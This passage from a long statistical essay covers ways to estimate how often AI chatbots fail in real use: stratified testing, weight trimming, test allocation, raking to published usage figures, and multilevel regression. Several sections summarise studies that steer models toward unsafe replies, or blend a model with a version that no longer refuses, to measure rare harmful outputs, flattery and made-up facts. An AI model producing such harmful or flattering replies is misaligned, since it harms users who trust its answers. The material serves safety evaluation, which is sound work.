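Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, address the similar problem of predicting a new policy's results from data collected under an old one that never took some of the actions. They split the estimate into a part that the data cover and a part that the data don't, and put bounds on the second. A failure rate lies between 0% and 100%, so an untested stratum can add between zero and its share of traffic to the overall failure rate.

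The table applies this to the invented product, with five failures outside the crisis stratum.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Tests | Failures | Estimated contribution per 100,000 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 93% | 9,950 | 5 | 47 | 98 |
| Crises | 5% | 50 | 0 | 0 | 291 |
| Untested languages | 2% | 0 | – | unknown | 2,000 |

The evaluator could report that her tests cover 98% of conversations, that the estimated failure rate among them is 48 per 100,000, and that the rate for all traffic is between 47 and 2,047 per 100,000, before allowing for chance. She should also say that only 50 tests cover the crises, because the 98% figure counts a stratum as covered whether it has 50 tests or thousands.

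A range from 47 to 2,047 is justified but too wide for most decisions. Khan and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming that outcomes change gradually between similar cases. For example, if related languages have a failure rate of 100 per 100,000, the evaluator might assume that the rate in the untested languages is at most 400 higher. That caps their rate at 500 and shrinks the range to 47–57. The test results can't confirm this assumption, so she should repeat the calculation with larger differences and report how quickly the range widens.

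### Trimming, merging and restricting

An evaluator who can't run more tests has several ways to steady the estimate, and each one changes what it measures.

Trimming caps the weights. With a cap of 3, a crisis failure adds about 31 per 100,000 instead of 100, and the effective sample size rises from 7,100 to 9,800. But crises now count as 1.6% of traffic instead of 5%. If the true rates are 1,000 per 100,000 in crises and 10 elsewhere, the average estimate is 25 instead of 59.5. Its standard error falls from 71 to 24, so the trimmed estimate is usually closer to the truth despite being too low on average. That may suit someone who wants the smallest typical error, but a safety report that uses such a method should disclose that it makes the system look less than half as dangerous as it is. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that trimming and similar remedies typically change the target population,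 which is a problem when people want to know about the cases with little or no data.

Merging strata has a similar effect. Suppose the evaluator combines crises with personal advice, which makes up 15% of traffic and has 1,950 tests. The combined stratum has 20% of both the traffic and the tests, so its weight is 1. But crises are a quarter of the combined traffic and only 2.5% of the combined tests. With the same true rates, the average overall estimate would be 15 per 100,000. Merging is harmless only if the two kinds of conversation fail about equally often, or if the test contains them in the right proportions. (Multilevel regression is a compromise that lets a small stratum borrow from the others without treating them as identical.)

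Restricting the target population is the most transparent of these remedies. The evaluator drops crises and reports a failure rate for the other 95% of traffic. That rate, 10 per 100,000, is unbiased for the traffic it covers, but a reader who takes it for the rate of the whole product will underestimate the product's rate by a factor of six. Restriction makes more sense if the developer also restricts the product, for example by blocking untested languages.

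### Where to add tests

An evaluator who can run more tests has to decide which strata to add them to. A stratum adds share² × SD²/*n* to the variance of the estimate, where SD is the standard deviation of the outcome in that stratum and *n* is the number of tests there. One more test therefore lowers the variance by about share² × SD²/*n*². With a fixed budget and equal costs, the best plan makes this reduction the same in every stratum, because otherwise moving a test from one stratum to another would improve the estimate. The number of tests in each stratum is then proportional to share × SD, which is the Neyman allocation rule from direct standardization.

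For a failure rate *r*, the standard deviation is √(*r*(1 − *r*)). In the example, the standard deviation is about 10% in crises and 1% elsewhere, so crises should get about 34% of the tests.

| Crisis tests out of 10,000 | Effective sample size (formula) | Standard error per 100,000 | Equally precise random sample of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7,100 | 71 | 1,200 |
| 500 (same share as traffic) | 10,000 | 24 | 10,100 |
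| 3,437 (Neyman) | 7,200 | 14 | 28,400 |

The formula gives the best and worst plans almost the same effective sample size. That size can never exceed the number of tests, so it can't reflect the Neyman plan's advantage over sampling from traffic.

The evaluator doesn't know the standard deviations before she tests. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a pilot that estimates them, followed by a main round that uses the estimates. If failures are rare, a pilot of 50 crises would probably find none, so the estimated standard deviation would be zero and the main round would include no crises. *TS-Neyman* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which a few early failures lead the evaluator to run too many tests on an unimportant stratum. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that with a small pilot,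 Neyman allocation can be less efficient than giving every group the same number of tests.

One alternative is to guess the variation from a cheaper source, such as another model's answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) groups questions by how much the meaning of those answers varies between attempts. Its allocation reduced the mean squared error to 83.7% of that from uniform sampling, while sampling equal numbers from each group reduced it to 90.9%. The gain is modest compared with that in the crisis example, where failures are concentrated in a small part of the traffic.

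For rare harms, an evaluator can also use the rule of three to set a minimum number of tests. If crises make up 5% of conversations, she needs 3 × 5%/0.0001 = 1,500 crisis tests without a failure to show that they add at most 10 failures per 100,000 conversations. She doesn't need a pilot to calculate this minimum, but a single failure would mean she needs more tests.

### Sampling rare replies from a less safe model

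The same prompt may also cause a failure only rarely, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may answer differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

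Sampling 10,000 replies per request is expensive, so the researchers sampled from a less safe version of the model and corrected for the difference. They made this version by steering. They averaged the model's internal activations on unsafe and on safe examples, and added the difference between the two averages while the model wrote its replies. Each reply then got the weight

w = probability that the original model writes this reply / probability that the steered model writes it.

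The estimated risk is the sum of the weights of the harmful replies, divided by the number of replies sampled. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the steered model does so 20% of the time. A thousand samples from the original would contain no harmful reply 90% of the time. A thousand from the steered model would contain about 200, with an average weight of 1/2,000. The estimate would then be 200 × (1/2,000)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which equals the original model's rate.

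This works well only if the steered model writes the same sort of harmful replies as the original would. If it writes very differently, most weights are close to zero and a few are huge, as with badly matched test prompts. Angell and colleagues reduced the mismatch by blending the two models' word probabilities and by letting the original model take over after the first part of the reply. They used 10% of the requests to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point, then applied the same settings to all of them.

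With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed closely with those from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, each tested on answers to 20 leading questions. The gain was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

The comparison excludes requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 direct samples, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful. If such a judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will be estimated at about 2 in 10,000, however many samples there are. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

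In a forum post, Pernice and Aranguri report a saving of up to 30 times with a different method. They blended a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version that no longer refuses requests, measured how often various blends complied, and extended the trend to the original model. The 30 measures how well the method separates prompts that ever produce a harmful reply in 100,000 attempts from those that don't, so it isn't comparable with Angell and colleagues' 10 to 20. The method beat importance sampling in their test, but their importance sampling drew directly from the unsafe version, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. Instead of weights, the method relies on the assumption that the trend continues in a straight line.

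These methods give a more precise estimate for the prompts an evaluator already has. They don't supply missing prompts, and small changes in a prompt can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 requests 25 times without trying to make them more dangerous. Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. An exact figure for the original question would therefore be a poor estimate of the risk from everyone who asks something similar.

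The researchers also used the estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group closely resembled some in the first. The test therefore doesn't show that the method can predict the risk from new kinds of request.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, searched for rare prompts instead of rare replies. They had each model give only its most likely answer, so a prompt either caused the bad behaviour or didn't. Their method moves towards worse behaviour in steps and multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so three steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a thousand. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated how often models produce extremely long or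 repetitive output. To make the probabilities well defined, the researchers generated prompts from random numbers, using the vocabulary of another language model. They state that the results are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. Turning them into a rate for real traffic would require knowing how often people write such prompts.

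## Raking test results to published usage figures

An outside evaluator who wants to weight test results by real use usually can't see users' conversations. She has to rely on the shares of use that companies publish, such as the share of messages on each topic or from each age group. A published share along one dimension is called a usage marginal. If 5% of conversations come from minors and 10% concern sensitive subjects, she can't tell from these marginals how many conversations with minors concern sensitive subjects. Raking estimates this overlap from the overlap in her own test set, and this can change the result considerably.

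### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages sent up to September 2026 on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It breaks them down by topic, plan, whether they concern work, and whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or expressing a view. It also gives shares by users' self-reported age and whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine.

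The page breaks down some of these dimensions by others. It gives the share of each topic's messages that came from each age group, and multiplying this by the topic's share of all messages gives a cross-tabulation of age and topic. But according to OpenAI's data dictionary for the first release, the sample includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, so the cross-tabulation leaves out minors, the group for whom a safety evaluator would most want it.

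The June 2026 Anthropic Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) sorts conversations with Claude by purpose (work, personal or coursework), type of output, product, hour of the day and the occupation whose tasks they resemble. It also cross-tabulates output and purpose. For example, more than 80% of conversations that produced guidance were personal. The main report doesn't break down conversations by age. Women made up 12% of the roughly 9,700 survey respondents it describes, but that figure can't serve as a marginal because the survey left out infrequent users and people chose whether to answer.

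Anthropic's online dashboard also gives figures for individual countries. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* used the dashboard to report that emotional support and wellbeing made up 1.6% of conversations in Uruguay.

### Raking step by step

Suppose a company reports that minors account for 5% of conversations and sensitive subjects for 10%. An evaluator could use either of two test sets of 1,000 prompts. All the figures are invented, and we assume she knows the failure rates from other testing, because 1,000 prompts are far too few to measure a rate of 10 per 100,000.

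| Kind of conversation | Failures per 100,000 | Test set 1 | Test set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, everyday | 10 | 400 | 450 |
| Adult, sensitive | 200 | 400 | 350 |
| Minor, everyday | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Minor, sensitive | 4,000 | 100 | 150 |

To rake test set 2, she first corrects the age shares. Adults make up 80% of the prompts and should make up 95%, so she multiplies the weight of every adult's prompt by 95/80 and every minor's by 5/20. Sensitive prompts now have 45.3% of the weight and should have 10%, so she rescales sensitive and everyday prompts in the same way. This shifts the age shares off target, so she corrects them again. The errors shrink with each round until both marginals match their targets.

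| Step | Adult, everyday | Adult, sensitive | Minor, everyday | Minor, sensitive | All minors | All sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set 2 | 45.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Match age | 53.4% | 41.6% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 45.3% |
| Match topic | 87.9% | 9.2% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 10.0% |
| Match age again | 86.0% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 10.4% |
| Match topic again | 86.4% | 8.6% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

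Multiplying the final shares by the failure rates gives about 82 failures per 100,000 conversations. If she had stopped after correcting each marginal once, minors would have received only 2.9% of the weight and the estimate would have been 61. Raked weights can be as uneven as any other importance weights, so they need the same checks.

### The overlap comes from the test set

Raking test set 1 gives about 48 failures per 100,000, although it has the same marginals as test set 2 (20% minors and 50% sensitive prompts). A developer who reported only these marginals would give the same description of both sets.

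The estimates differ because raking keeps the test set's own association between age and topic. In test set 2, the odds that a prompt is sensitive are 150 to 50 for minors and 350 to 450 for adults, a ratio of 3.9. Each step of raking multiplies the weights of all the minors' prompts, or all the sensitive ones, by a single number, which cancels out of the ratio. The ratio is therefore still 3.9 after raking, which gives an estimate that 28% of minors' use is sensitive. In test set 1 the ratio is 1, so the estimate for minors is 10%, the same as for adults.

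Neither ratio is evidence about real users. The designer of test set 2 may have added prompts from minors in distress because those are the most dangerous cases, and that choice raises the raked estimate by 70%.

The published marginals allow a much wider range. If *p* is the share of all conversations that are both sensitive and from minors, then adults have 10% − *p* of sensitive use, minors have 5% − *p* of everyday use, and the remaining 85% + *p* is everyday use by adults. The overall rate is

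10 × (85% + *p*) + 200 × (10% − *p*) + 20 × (5% − *p*) + 4,000 × *p* = 29.5 + 3,790 × *p*.

The overall rate could be anywhere from 29.5 per 100,000, if minors never discuss sensitive subjects (*p* = 0), to 219 per 100,000, if they discuss nothing else (*p* = 5%). If the company published *p* to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, readers could calculate the overall rate to within about 2 per 100,000, provided the other figures are right.

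### Calibration weighting

In 1992, the statisticians Jean-Claude Deville and Carl-Erik Särndal showed that raking is a special case of a broader method called calibration weighting. The analyst gives each case a starting weight *d*, then looks for new weights *w* that match all the published totals and stay as close as possible to the starting ones:

minimize the sum of distance(*w*, *d*), subject to: sum of *w* × *x* = published totals.

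Here *x* lists the characteristics of a case. They can be categories, as in raking, or numbers such as the length of a conversation, so the analyst can use a published average as well as published shares. She can also combine a cross-tabulation of some dimensions with marginals for others.

The definition of distance determines the weights. Raking uses *w* × ln(*w*/*d*) − *w* + *d*, which leads to weights of the form

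*w* = *d* × exp(sum of λ × *x*),

with one number λ for each characteristic. An exponential is always positive, so no case can have a negative weight. The other common choice, (*w* − *d*)²/*d*, gives *w* = *d* × (1 + sum of λ × *x*). The analyst can solve this in a single step, but some weights may fall below zero. For test set 2, it matches both marginals exactly by giving minors' sensitive conversations a share of −1.9%. The estimated failure rate is then −42.5 per 100,000.

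Deville and Särndal also proposed distances that keep the weights within chosen limits. They proved that the choice of distance makes little difference in a large random sample whose starting weights already correct for how it was drawn. The proof doesn't cover an evaluator's test set, because its prompts aren't a random sample of the product's traffic.

### Bounds when the overlap is unknown

An evaluator can report every estimate that the marginals allow, instead of borrowing the overlap. Marbach (2026) developed this approach in *Bounding MrP* for political scientists who estimate public opinion in small regions. These researchers use a multilevel model to predict the opinion of each type of person, then weight the predictions by each type's share of the region's population. But censuses often don't publish those shares for every combination of characteristics.

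Marbach treats the missing shares as unknowns that can't be negative, must add up to 100%, and must agree with the published tables. Finding the mixes that give the lowest and highest estimates is then a linear programming problem, which standard software solves exactly. With only two marginals and four kinds of conversation, as in the example of minors, the same calculation has only one unknown, *p*. A raked estimate always lies between the lowest and highest estimates if the raking matched the same tables.

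The main test used Swiss referendums. The census gives the joint distribution of age, gender and education in each of the 26 cantons but doesn't record which party people support, so Marbach used each canton's party vote shares as the marginal distribution of party support. Across four referendums, the bounds were on average only 1.6 percentage points apart. In three of the four, even the worst estimate within the bounds had a smaller mean squared error than the usual estimate, which left party support out of the weighting.

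A second test used votes on same-sex marriage in 174 state senate districts in the United States, with age as the extra marginal. Adding age did not clearly improve the estimates. Their mean squared error was between 0.011 and 0.016, depending on where each estimate fell within the bounds, compared with 0.013 without age. An earlier study by Lucas Leemann and Fabio Wasserfallen had reported that adding age helped, but Marbach found that the improvement came from a coding error that gave each age group the effect estimated for the next younger one. The earlier study's method also adjusted each marginal only once, and some of its estimates fell outside the bounds.

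The narrow Swiss bounds depended on the modeling assumption that supporting a particular party had the same effect at every age and level of education. When Marbach let the effect of party vary with age, gender and education, the average width rose to 4.6 points.

The example of minors has much wider bounds for the same reason. If a sensitive subject added 190 failures per 100,000 for everyone and being a minor added 10, minors' sensitive conversations would have a rate of 210, and the overall rate would be 29.5 whatever the overlap. If the two effects multiplied instead, the rate would be 400 (the adult everyday rate of 10, times 20 for the subject and 2 for age), and the bounds would be 29.5 and 39. At the example's rate of 4,000, the bounds are 29.5 and 219. Safety evaluators worry about this kind of combination, so they should expect wider bounds than the Swiss ones and distrust narrow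 bounds from a model that leaves the combination out.

Other evidence can narrow the range. Suppose surveys suggest that between 10% and 30% of minors' use is sensitive. Then *p* is between 0.5% and 1.5%, and the overall rate is between 48 and 86. Marbach's method can use limits like these together with the published tables. It doesn't identify a most likely value within the bounds, so reporting the midpoint adds an assumption. The bounds also exclude chance error in the failure rates, which the evaluator has to add separately.

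### Matching a rival's published averages

Drug companies have a similar problem when they compare their product with a competitor's. *Population adjustment methods for indirect comparisons*, a review of appraisals by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), explains that a company has individual records from its own trial but very often only published summaries of its competitors' trials. Matching-adjusted indirect comparison, introduced in 2010, reweights the company's patients so that their average characteristics match those of the competitor's patients. If the competitor's patients were older, for example, the company's older patients get more weight. The weights have the same exponential form as in raking.

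The comparison is more reliable if both trials also tested a shared treatment, such as a placebo. The analyst can then calculate

benefit of A over B = (A − placebo, reweighted) − (B − placebo, as published).

This is called an anchored comparison. Two AI developers could do the same by testing a common reference model along with their own. If one developer's graders miss the same share of failures in both models, even half, the ratio of the two models' measured failure rates will still be right. Without an anchor, weighting can't correct for the missed failures.

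Unanchored comparisons are nevertheless becoming more common in drug appraisal, where some trials give every patient the same treatment. *Quantitative bias analysis for unmeasured confounding in unanchored population-adjusted indirect comparisons* cites a review that found 102 submissions with such trials in 2019, up from 8 in 2011. The paper recommends calculating how strongly an unmeasured difference between the patients would have to affect the outcome to change the conclusion.

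Companies adopted the matching method before statisticians had studied it thoroughly. *Methods for Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons in Health Technology Appraisal* (Phillippo, Ades and colleagues, 2017) called it "largely untested" despite its growing popularity. *The Statistical Performance of Matching-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons* (Cheng, Ayyagari and Signorovitch, 2019) later set out its assumptions and examined its errors in simulations. The paper cautions that many differences in how two trials were designed and run can still bias the result.

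Matching can also make an estimate worse. *Conflating marginal and conditional treatment effects* (2020) advises against it when a few patients carry most of the weight, which it says is fairly common in practice. *Effect modification in anchored indirect treatment comparisons* (2020) says matching is unnecessary if none of the patients' characteristics changes how well one drug works relative to the other. In that case, the ordinary anchored comparison is more precise. Like raking, matching on averages doesn't account for how characteristics overlap. Two trials can both have 40% elderly patients and 30% severe cases but very different numbers of severely ill elderly patients.

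Two companies can reach opposite conclusions from the same pair of trials when a characteristic affects the two treatments to different degrees, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *A critical assessment of matching-adjusted indirect comparisons in relation to target populations*. Each company matches its own patients to the rival's, so the two comparisons apply to different populations.

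The same contradiction arose with the invented chatbots X and Y when Y failed less often than X in crises but not in other uses. Each chatbot had the lower failure rate under the other's mix of uses. If each developer reweighted its results to the rival's mix, both could truthfully claim to have the safer product.

*Arbitrated Indirect Treatment Comparisons* (2025) proposes that a neutral arbitrator have both companies use one common population. Only some versions of the method require the companies to give the arbitrator their patients' records. For AI products, a regulator could choose the shared mix of users and uses.

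### Mismatched categories, units and traffic

Raking assumes that the published categories match the evaluator's. OpenAI's seven broad topics don't include a "sensitive" one. Its data dictionary places relationships and personal reflection under "self-expression", together with greetings, games and role play, and places health advice under "practical guidance". An evaluator who treated self-expression as her sensitive stratum would count small talk as sensitive and miss questions about medication. The dictionary also includes the instructions given to the classifiers, so she could label her test prompts the same way and rake to OpenAI's topics. She would still have to estimate how much of each topic is sensitive.

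The units have to match too. OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations. Suppose sensitive conversations contain 20 messages on average and everyday ones contain 5. If 10% of messages are sensitive, only 2.7% of conversations are. Using 2.7% instead of 10% would lower the estimate from test set 1 from 48 to 21 failures per 100,000 conversations. Sampling methods can also change the shares that a single company reports. According to a copy of its data download page, OpenAI now samples messages uniformly, whereas its earlier usage study sampled conversations and picked one message from each, so some of the reported shares differ.

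Published tables may also disagree slightly with each other. To protect privacy, OpenAI adds random noise to each table and rounds shares to a tenth of a percentage point. The share of messages from people aged 18 to 24 in the age table may therefore differ from the share calculated by combining the table of topics with the table of ages within each topic. If they do differ, no set of weights can match both, so raking would never converge and Marbach's bounds would not exist. The evaluator would then have to leave out one table or accept an approximate match. Rounding matters most for small strata, since a share of 0.15% would appear as 0.1% or 0.2%.

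The mix of uses also changes at weekends. Anthropic found that personal use rose from about 35% of chat conversations with Claude on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that requests for emotional support and medical advice became more common. An evaluator who raked to weekday figures would give these conversations too little weight.

Traffic missing from a usage report is harder to correct for, because raking can only match the traffic the report covers. OpenAI's figures for individuals omit business accounts and its coding product, Codex. According to the copy of the download page, the sample also excludes deleted content and users who opted out of model training. People may be especially likely to delete or withhold conversations about private troubles. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's earlier study excluded users under 18, although a survey by Common Sense Media found that about one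 in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships.

Some usage reports also exclude people who broke the rules. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, which sorts messages into 53 categories, excludes banned users as well as minors. An evaluator who weighted her test results to match its mix of messages would be forecasting failures for a population without the people OpenAI had caught misusing the product.

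## Multilevel regression and poststratification for sparse strata

An evaluator who knows how real traffic divides among the strata also needs a failure rate for each one, but many strata will have only a few tests or none. In multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), she first fits a model that uses results from well-tested strata to help estimate failure rates in the others. She then averages the model's predictions, weighting each stratum by its share of the target population. The Swiss referendum estimates came from this method.

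### Partial pooling

Suppose the evaluator has tested many kinds of conversation and found an average failure rate of 0.2%. She runs 50 tests in a new stratum, and one fails. The raw rate is 2%, but a single failure is weak evidence that this stratum is ten times as bad as the rest. Partial pooling combines the 50 tests with what she knows about the other strata. If she treats that knowledge (the prior) as worth 500 tests, it counts as 1 failure in 500, and

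pooled estimate = (1 + failures in the stratum) / (500 + tests in the stratum).

| Results in the stratum | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 50 tests | 0% | 1/550 = 0.18% |
| 1 failure in 50 tests | 2% | 2/550 = 0.36% |
| 100 failures in 5,000 tests | 2% | 101/5,500 = 1.84% |

With 50 tests, the stratum's own results get 50/550, or 9%, of the weight. With 5,000 tests they get 91%.

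The prior counts for more when the strata differ less. If their true rates have a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of SD, the prior counts for roughly *m*(1 − *m*)/SD² tests. A standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points gives about 500 tests. A full percentage point gives only about 20, and 1 failure in 50 would then give an estimate of 1.5%. A multilevel model estimates the standard deviation from the results of all the strata, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess it.

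Pooling also narrows the uncertainty. With no failures in this stratum's 50 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 5.8% from those tests alone and 0.5% after pooling. The whole improvement comes from assuming that the stratum resembles the others.

### The model and the weighting

With several characteristics, the evaluator can use a logistic model. If *p* is the failure rate in a stratum, then

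ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = baseline + topic effect + language effect + user-group effect.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of failure. It can take any value, while *p* always stays between 0 and 1. The effects vary around zero:

topic effects ~ Normal(0, σ²_topic)

language effects ~ Normal(0, σ²_language)

user-group effects ~ Normal(0, σ²_group)

The model estimates each σ from the data. If topics hardly differ, σ_topic is small and the model pulls every topic's estimate close to the average. If they differ widely, it leaves the estimates for well-tested topics almost unchanged.

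For the earlier example of 2,400 strata (twenty topics, thirty languages and four age groups), the model needs only 54 effects, a baseline and three values of σ, so it can predict a failure rate for a stratum that nobody tested. Suppose the baseline failure rate is 0.2%, and the odds of failure are 5 times as high for self-harm, twice as high in Swahili and 1.5 times as high for minors. The odds for minors who write about self-harm in Swahili are 15 times the baseline odds, which gives a failure rate of 2.9%.

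That prediction assumes that the effects multiply. In the earlier example of minors and sensitive subjects, this assumption would have given a tenth of the true rate. The evaluator can add an effect for each combination of topic and user group, with its own σ, but she needs tests of the dangerous combination to estimate that combination's effect.

Poststratification then gives

overall failure rate = sum over strata of (share of traffic × predicted rate).

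She can average the same predictions over only the Swahili strata to estimate the rate for Swahili speakers. She needs the usage share for every combination of characteristics, so if she has only the marginals, she will need raking or bounds. To measure the uncertainty, she draws many plausible sets of effects from the fitted model and repeats the averaging for each.

### Forecasting an election from Xbox users

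The best-known test of MRP used a daily poll that users of the Xbox games console could answer during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) analysed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men were 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

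Wang and colleagues adjusted for sex, race, age, education, state, party identification, ideology and vote in 2008. The combinations make 176,256 cells, about one for every two respondents. One logistic model predicted whether a person supported either major candidate, and another predicted whether a person who did so supported Barack Obama. Both included Obama's 2008 share of the vote in each state, so the models pulled the estimates for a state with few respondents towards those for states with a similar voting history. The researchers took the population shares from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters, since the 2012 figures wouldn't have been available before the election.

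On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was off by 0.6 percentage points. Across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the average error was 2.5 points. Women aged 65 and over were rare on Xbox, but the estimate of their support for Obama was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. An accurate total doesn't guarantee accurate strata, though, and the estimates for some larger groups were worse. Obama's support was overestimated by 7 points among white moderates and by 5 points among both white independents and white liberals.

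The test was also retrospective. Wang and colleagues say only that their method could in theory have produced forecasts during the campaign. Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild (2017) studied the 2016 election in *Non-Representative Surveys* and claim that their model, using a single poll, was at least as accurate as averages of traditional public polls. Rothschild worked on both studies, so this isn't independent confirmation.

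AI failures would be harder to estimate than votes. The Xbox sample was unbalanced but not sparse, since women made up only 7% of it but still numbered about 24,000. Voters were also split almost evenly between the candidates, whereas at a failure rate of 0.2%, a sample of the same size (345,858 tests) would contain only about 700 failures to divide among all the strata. Party identification and past votes predict a person's vote very well, but nobody has shown that topic, language and age predict chatbot failures as reliably.

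### Missing predictors

MRP can give inaccurate estimates if the model leaves out something that affects the outcome and is more common in the target population than in the sample. Marbach notes that omitting predictors can make the estimates inconsistent, so they may not approach the truth however large the survey is. The Swiss referendum estimates, for example, were usually less accurate when the weighting left out party support.

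Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of long conversations and 0.1% of short ones. In every stratum, long conversations make up 5% of the tests but 30% of the traffic. A model that includes only topic, language and user group would estimate a failure rate of about 0.15%, while the true rate is 0.37%. Running more tests with the same proportion of long conversations would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. The evaluator has to add length to the model and find out how common long conversations are in each stratum of real traffic.

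### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published software for the modelling step. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on ordinary benchmarks and on tests of AI agents. In one example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% for coding (range 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning. Such ranges help an evaluator judge whether a system has clearly crossed a safety threshold.

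Combining all the answers would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two domains, at roughly two thirds. Neither figure forecasts a real product's accuracy. If 90% of a product's requests were for coding, its expected accuracy would be about 51%, and calculating that requires poststratification.

Another example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. The systems attempted each task repeatedly, and on most tasks they either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues therefore gave each task its own success rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) also separates random variation between attempts from differences between tasks.

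The same distinction matters in safety tests, because the evaluator learns little about other prompts by repeating one. Suppose her 50 tests are ten attempts at each of five prompts, and all ten attempts at one prompt fail. The pooled estimate is 11/550, or 2%, if she counts 10 failures in 50 tests, but 2/505, or 0.4%, if she counts one failure in five prompts.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with simpler methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related results. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. This stability doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, since a strong prior also keeps an estimate from moving. Such models remain "largely absent" from AI evaluation practice, according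 to the paper.

One exception is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet. The researchers fitted statistical models with and without partial pooling across five tasks. They compared these models using cross-validation, which checks how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting, and chose one with pooling.

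*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much pooling improves estimates for small groups. The researchers tested a system that predicted which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Race, age and gender divided the patients into 32 groups, and eight groups had fewer than ten patients in a sample of 5,000. The researchers drew 20 such samples from about 74,000 admissions and compared the estimates with each group's actual figures in the full data.

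Herlihy and colleagues' regression was much more accurate than calculating each group's figures separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older formulas that simply pull each group's estimate towards the average did about as well, so an evaluator may not need an elaborate model. A more complex Bayesian regression was less accurate, and its intervals missed the true value too often. This may be partly because, unlike Herlihy and colleagues' method, it had no separate term for each combination of race, age and gender.

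These studies don't weight their estimates by how people use a product. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to doing this. Its model, HIP-LLM, pools results from related kinds of task, such as coding in Python and in C++, and weights them by an "operational profile", the software engineers' term for a mix of uses. It also estimates the chance of completing a given number of tasks without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, for example, the chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure is 37%.

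Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call OpenAI's research on ChatGPT use the most comprehensive data of this kind, but they demonstrate their method on benchmark datasets. They also assume that each task starts in a new chat, which excludes long conversations and agents that remember earlier tasks.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects the number of incidents in deployment by multiplying the average failure rate on 90 prompts by the expected number of queries, as if users sent those prompts equally often. No published study seems to have used both steps of MRP to estimate an AI product's rate of harmful failures from its real traffic shares. Williams and colleagues don't need strata in their forecasts for OpenAI because they sample real conversations uniformly.

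### How pooling can hide a dangerous stratum

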